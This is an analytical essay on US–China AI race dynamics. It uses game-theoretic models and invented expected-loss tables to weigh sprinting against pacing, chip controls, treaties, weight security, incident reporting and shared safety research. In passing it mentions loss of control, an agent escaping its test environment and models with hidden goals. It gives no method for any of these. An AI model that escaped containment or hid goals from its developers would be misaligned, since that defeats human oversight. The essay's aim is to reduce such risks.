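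When everyone's capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. Anthropic's present condition for pausing similarly depends on having a significant lead over a competitor. Each company can defend such a condition on its own, but in the table, two bitter rivals who both set their safety level by their lead still end in disaster two times out of three.

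The model also suggests that people may pay too much attention to China. In a race between four American teams and one Chinese team, all bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability, removing the Chinese team lowers the chance of disaster only from 80 to 75 percent. Real American companies probably mind losing to each other less than losing to China, so the example understates China's importance, but their rivalry would remain dangerous without China.

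The model leaves out the decision to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that it does not account for the incentives behind each player's investment. The model assumes every team wants to be first, so it can't show what happens if China isn't racing or would stop if America did. It also assumes that teams can't copy or steal each other's work and that they all feel the same enmity.

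The model also caps enmity at 1, so it excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. It does cover teams that would risk a disaster to avoid losing, and governments may behave like them. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could revive the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

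### When holding back is stable

Abraham and colleagues at RAND start with the decision to race. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Whichever builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

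A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of being first. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 20 percent chance of winning. Accelerating alone gains 0.3 × 80, or 24. If *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each races whatever the other does. If *c* is 40, they are in a coordination game, and each races if it expects the other to and holds back otherwise.

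*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, reaches a similar result by a different method. Its author calculates that, for someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable if the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. For someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. One reader objected that leaders might value winning far more than this, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the same game a trust dilemma.

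In RAND's model, a country should always race if its rival does. This is partly because the model assumes that a second racer adds no danger, so *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If the second racer added a further cost of more than 24 in the example above, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the countries' strategies.

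They also consider countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn something from AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 40 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. If both countries fix their pace at the start, mutual restraint is stable only if racing alone would earn a country less than about 1.8 extra per round. Companies can earn a great deal by having the best model, so commercial profit could break an agreement that fear of catastrophe would otherwise sustain. The threat of retaliation can help preserve the agreement, but only if each country can detect cheating.

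In RAND's model, both governments see the same dangers, but in reality they may not. If Washington thinks *c* is 40 and Beijing thinks it is 10, Washington would keep an agreement that Beijing would expect to gain from breaking. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. But a risk changes a government's behaviour only if its leaders believe the risk is real, so persuading Chinese officials that loss of control is a danger could help a treaty as much as negotiating its terms.

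### Three dangers

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, and humans could lose control of AI. A country that races protects itself only against the first danger, and only if it wins.

War could come from confusion as well as fear, since if one country had secretly hacked the other's forces, both might enter a crisis expecting to win. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would also make a crisis there more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a government would deliberately attack to stop a rival's AI programme, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither the United States nor China would lightly attack another nuclear power. They think an attack could become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

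A race makes loss of control more likely by taking time and researchers away from safety work. The "unilateralist's curse" adds to the risk, because if several developers judge separately whether a system is safe to build, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. The curse also applies among American companies, so it would remain if China left the race.

People will nearly always favour speed if they consider only the danger of a Chinese victory, and pacing if they consider only the other two dangers. Anyone who takes all three seriously has to weigh them against each other.

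### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. America can either sprint, developing frontier AI as fast as it can, or pace itself. China is a committed racer with probability *p*, a reactive racer with probability *q*, and otherwise a non-racer. A catastrophe, whether a war or a loss of control, does 100 units of harm, and a Chinese lead does 40.

| Who sprints | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of a Chinese lead | Expected loss |
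|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20 + 8 = 28 |
| America only | 0.12 | 0 | 12 |
| China only | 0.15 | 0.60 | 15 + 24 = 39 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |

If America sprints, committed and reactive racers also sprint, so the expected loss is 28 against either and 12 against a non-racer. If America paces, only a committed racer sprints, so the expected loss is 39 against a committed racer and 5 against a reactive racer or a non-racer.

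Averaged over the three kinds of rival, the loss is 12 + 16*p* + 16*q* from sprinting and 5 + 34*p* from pacing. Sprinting is therefore better only if *p* is more than (7 + 16*q*)/18.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that China is a committed racer and no chance that it is a reactive one. The expected loss is 20 from sprinting and 22 from pacing, so America should sprint. Now suppose the chance of a committed racer is still 50 percent but the chance of a reactive one is 30 percent. The expected loss from pacing is still 22, because a reactive racer holds back when America does. The expected loss from sprinting rises to 24.8, because sprinting would provoke a reactive racer, so America should pace. Two people can therefore agree on how likely China is to be a committed racer and still disagree about sprinting, because they disagree about what China would do if it isn't one.

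The loss assigned to a Chinese lead matters just as much. If it rises from 40 to 100, making a Chinese lead as bad as a catastrophe, and the probabilities stay the same (*p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.3), the expected loss is 34.4 for sprinting and 40 for pacing, so sprinting is again the better plan. The better plan switches from pacing to sprinting when the loss from a Chinese lead reaches 60.

The example treats America as a single actor with only two speeds. A real government could pace a little, or pace in some areas and not others. The numbers also depend on policy, since chip controls could reduce the chance of a Chinese lead and also make China more likely to race.

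### Taking away one premise at a time

The earlier test of safety plans was whether each recommendation would still hold if one of the six premises about China were false. The table applies the same test to five decisions that laboratories, funders and campaigners make.

| If this premise is false | Conditions for pausing | Chip controls | Treaty work | China expertise | Public advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
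| China aims to build AGI first | Depend on rival models, not Beijing's intentions | Weaker case | Easier but less urgent | Watch for a change of aim | Stop citing a Chinese AGI programme |
| The state can direct the effort | Track each Chinese company | Still useful | Much weaker case | Study companies more than ministries | Stop treating China as one competitor |
| China is close enough to overtake | Allow longer pauses | Keep them if they explain the gap | Less urgent | Measure the gap | Stop saying that any delay loses the lead |
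| China would take less care | Don't assume an American lead is safer | Must rest on national interest | Easier to agree on standards | Study how companies test | Admit when the aim is national advantage |
| The first to AGI gains lasting power | Allow longer pauses | Weaker case | Less reason to cheat | Less valuable | Drop "winner takes all" |
| China would not match restraint | Offer to pause if others do | Could be a bargaining chip | Strongest case | Study what Beijing would accept | Ask for a mutual slowdown |

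The assumption that a lead brings lasting power matters most in the worked example. If the loss from a Chinese lead is less than 12.5, pacing is better even when China is certain to sprint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar adjustment to the payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*. They doubt that winning brings domination, so they cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. Racing is then no longer the better choice against a rival that holds back.

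That threshold of 12.5 is awkward for safety organisations in particular. Someone who cares only about catastrophe would put the harm from a Chinese lead at zero, apart from any catastrophe it causes, and so would never sprint in this example. The danger of Chinese carelessness would justify sprinting by itself only if China sprinting alone were more dangerous than both countries sprinting at once. A safety organisation that wants America to sprint must either believe this or admit that it also wants to prevent Chinese dominance for its own sake. Both positions are defensible, but they need different evidence.

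If China is not close, America can pace with little risk. Suppose China's chance of leading falls from 0.60 to 0.10 when it sprints alone, and from 0.20 to zero when both countries sprint. If China is committed to racing, America's loss is then 19 if it paces and 20 if it sprints. But chip controls may be what keeps China behind, and if so, removing them would bring China close again. A laboratory that relies on the gap for a long pause should therefore check what maintains the gap.

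If the Chinese government can forbid training runs but can't make an AGI project succeed by ordering one, China is a weaker competitor in a race but still a useful treaty partner. People who work on treaties should therefore study the government's power to forbid training runs, since a treaty would require little else from China.

Chip controls can make pacing safer, as Amodei argues, but could also provoke the race they guard against. Suppose they cut the chance that China leads, when it sprints alone, from 0.60 to 0.40. If *p*, the chance that China sprints, stays at 0.5, the expected loss from pacing falls from 22 to 18. If the controls also raise *p* above about 0.65, the expected loss rises above 22. There is so far little evidence that American pressure has made the Chinese state race to AGI, which favours the controls. It would count against them if a new round led Beijing to gather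 its best chips and researchers into a single project.

Knowing which kind of rival it faced would reduce America's expected loss, because it could sprint against a committed racer and pace otherwise. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.3, the loss would fall from 22 to 16.5, or from 34.4 to 22.5 if a Chinese lead counts as a loss of 100. No expert can say for certain which kind of rival China is, but the calculation supports funding people who can read Chinese budgets and procurement notices and will publish what they find, even when it undermines the funder's strategy. Their research is much less useful to a funder who would recommend the same policy whatever they found.

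Campaigners can change what each government expects the other to do. If talk of a race convinced a reactive racer that America was going to sprint, both countries could sprint, with a loss of 28 instead of 5. A campaign for an American slowdown can also fail if it relies on the claim that China isn't racing, because one report of a secret Chinese programme would discredit it. A more robust argument is that the present lead allows a short delay whatever China intends, but a long delay needs a larger lead or an agreement.

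All six premises also matter less if safety measures barely slow development. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the case for dropping rules depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that moving faster makes the country more secure. Abiri rejects all three, and says companies report that well-designed rules streamline their work. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so it is limited evidence about AI. Rendall and colleagues think it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. The delay probably depends on the measure, since reporting an accident takes days, while a thorough search for hidden goals in a new model could take months.

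A laboratory could therefore treat three kinds of safety measure differently. It could adopt measures that take little time or money without waiting for competitors. It could pause for a few weeks whenever its tests reveal a serious danger, because even the lower estimates of the American lead over China are much longer than that. For a longer pause, it could state how far ahead it must be, which competitors count, and what evidence or promises from them would let it continue the pause. It would still risk losing its place to another American company, whatever it learned about China.

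### Wrongly assuming that China isn't racing

Critics of the race premise can make the opposite mistake. If China is a committed racer and America paces because it believes otherwise, the loss in the worked example is 39 instead of 28, an increase of 11. With these numbers, the worst mistake is sprinting against a reactive racer, which adds 23 to the loss by provoking a race that nobody wanted. Sprinting against a non-racer adds 7.

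That ranking depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. If it counts as 100 units of harm, pacing against a committed racer and sprinting against a reactive one each result in 35 more units than necessary. Anyone who thinks Chinese dominance would be about as bad as extinction should therefore be equally worried about both mistakes.

A person can also be right about the Chinese government and still make this mistake, because DeepSeek or Moonshot could take the lead during a long American halt without any state programme. The government might take an interest only after the company had succeeded.

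Pacing while China sprints does less harm if America can notice and change course. Suppose America sees early signs that China is sprinting and speeds up in time to cut its loss from 39 to 32. With *p* at 0.5, the average loss from pacing is then 18.5, which is less than the loss of 20 from sprinting even when there is no chance that China is a reactive racer. A plan for pacing should therefore specify in advance which signs would end it, such as researchers from several rival companies moving into one state laboratory.

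America would also need to keep enough chips, electricity and staff to speed up again. Keeping them makes pacing safer for America but more alarming for China, because a paused project with everything in place looks like preparation to race ahead. An agreement could limit how quickly either side can restart.

Sabotage is another possible response if China keeps racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that carefully designed deterrence might buy time, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed imminent. They doubt it could stop AI development permanently, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually let developers make progress without large data centres. Deterrence also depends on both governments expecting sabotage. If Chinese leaders don't take the threat seriously, they may keep going until someone attacks.

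### Actions that hold up either way

Some actions seem useful whatever China does. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller build a strategy around this idea. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops. They say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. Part of it is to make the AI industry more resilient, which would help against accidents, criminals and hostile states alike. Another part is to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. That part depends more on the arms race assumption, because a rival that reacts to American moves might respond by building more weapons.

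**Securing model weights** is useful whichever of the three kinds of rival China is. It stops a committed racer from stealing the American lead, and it makes a pause safer if the rival is reactive. Even if China had no interest in racing, criminals and other governments could want the weights. A mutual slowdown would need good security too, since a thief could keep developing a model its makers had agreed not to improve.

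How a company secures its weights can still depend on whether it assumes an arms race with China. Locking down computers and limiting who can copy files make sense either way, but excluding researchers because they were born in China makes sense only if Chinese spying is a large enough danger to outweigh the loss of their work. Strong security could also make deterrence more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if governments could no longer sabotage each other's projects with cyberattacks, the only threat left might be to bomb the data centres. Companies should secure their weights anyway, but governments that rely on the threat of sabotage would need to plan for that risk.

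**Incident reporting** inside the United States depends on none of the six premises. If an agent escapes its test environment, all American companies can learn from the incident, and the government would need to know about it even if there were no Chinese laboratories. Reporting slows a company only slightly, so the company loses little if China turns out to be racing.

Reporting incidents to China is less straightforward. If China is committed to racing, it might learn from a detailed report how to attack computer systems or how capable an unreleased American model is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams usually take more risks when they know more about their rivals' capabilities. A report that describes the harm and the steps to contain it, but omits the method and the AI model's test scores, would avoid most of this danger. If China is not racing, governments could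 safely share more.

**Verification research**, which develops ways to check that others are keeping an agreement, is most valuable if China is a reactive racer, because it would let each government act on the other's promise to hold back. If China is a committed racer that refuses every agreement, the research will have been partly wasted, but some of its tools could still help the United States enforce its chip rules or check that American companies keep their promises to each other. The research costs little compared with a single large training run, but it takes years, so waiting for proof of China's intentions would probably mean starting too late.

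Verification research tacitly assumes that governments can control their own companies well enough to make a promise worth checking. It can also cause the information problem in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because inspectors who measure exactly how capable each side's AI is might show the leader that its rival is just behind. Tools that confirm a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about it would be safer. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually, so methods that only count chips will not work forever.

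**Sharing safety research** also seems to work in every case, because no government gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share solutions to the alignment problem in the same way, and to bring Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. They think sharing would also signal that the United States doesn't want a race.

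Whether sharing helps against a committed racer depends on how bad its victory would be. A technique that lets China keep control of a superintelligence might prevent a catastrophe but leave China dominant. If the harm of a catastrophe is 100, that outcome is a large improvement if the harm of Chinese dominance is 40, but no improvement if it is also 100. An official who thinks Chinese dominance is at least as bad as a catastrophe would keep the technique secret. Methods for detecting dangerous behaviour are easier to share than methods for making a model obey, because they help a developer know when to stop without helping it as much to win.
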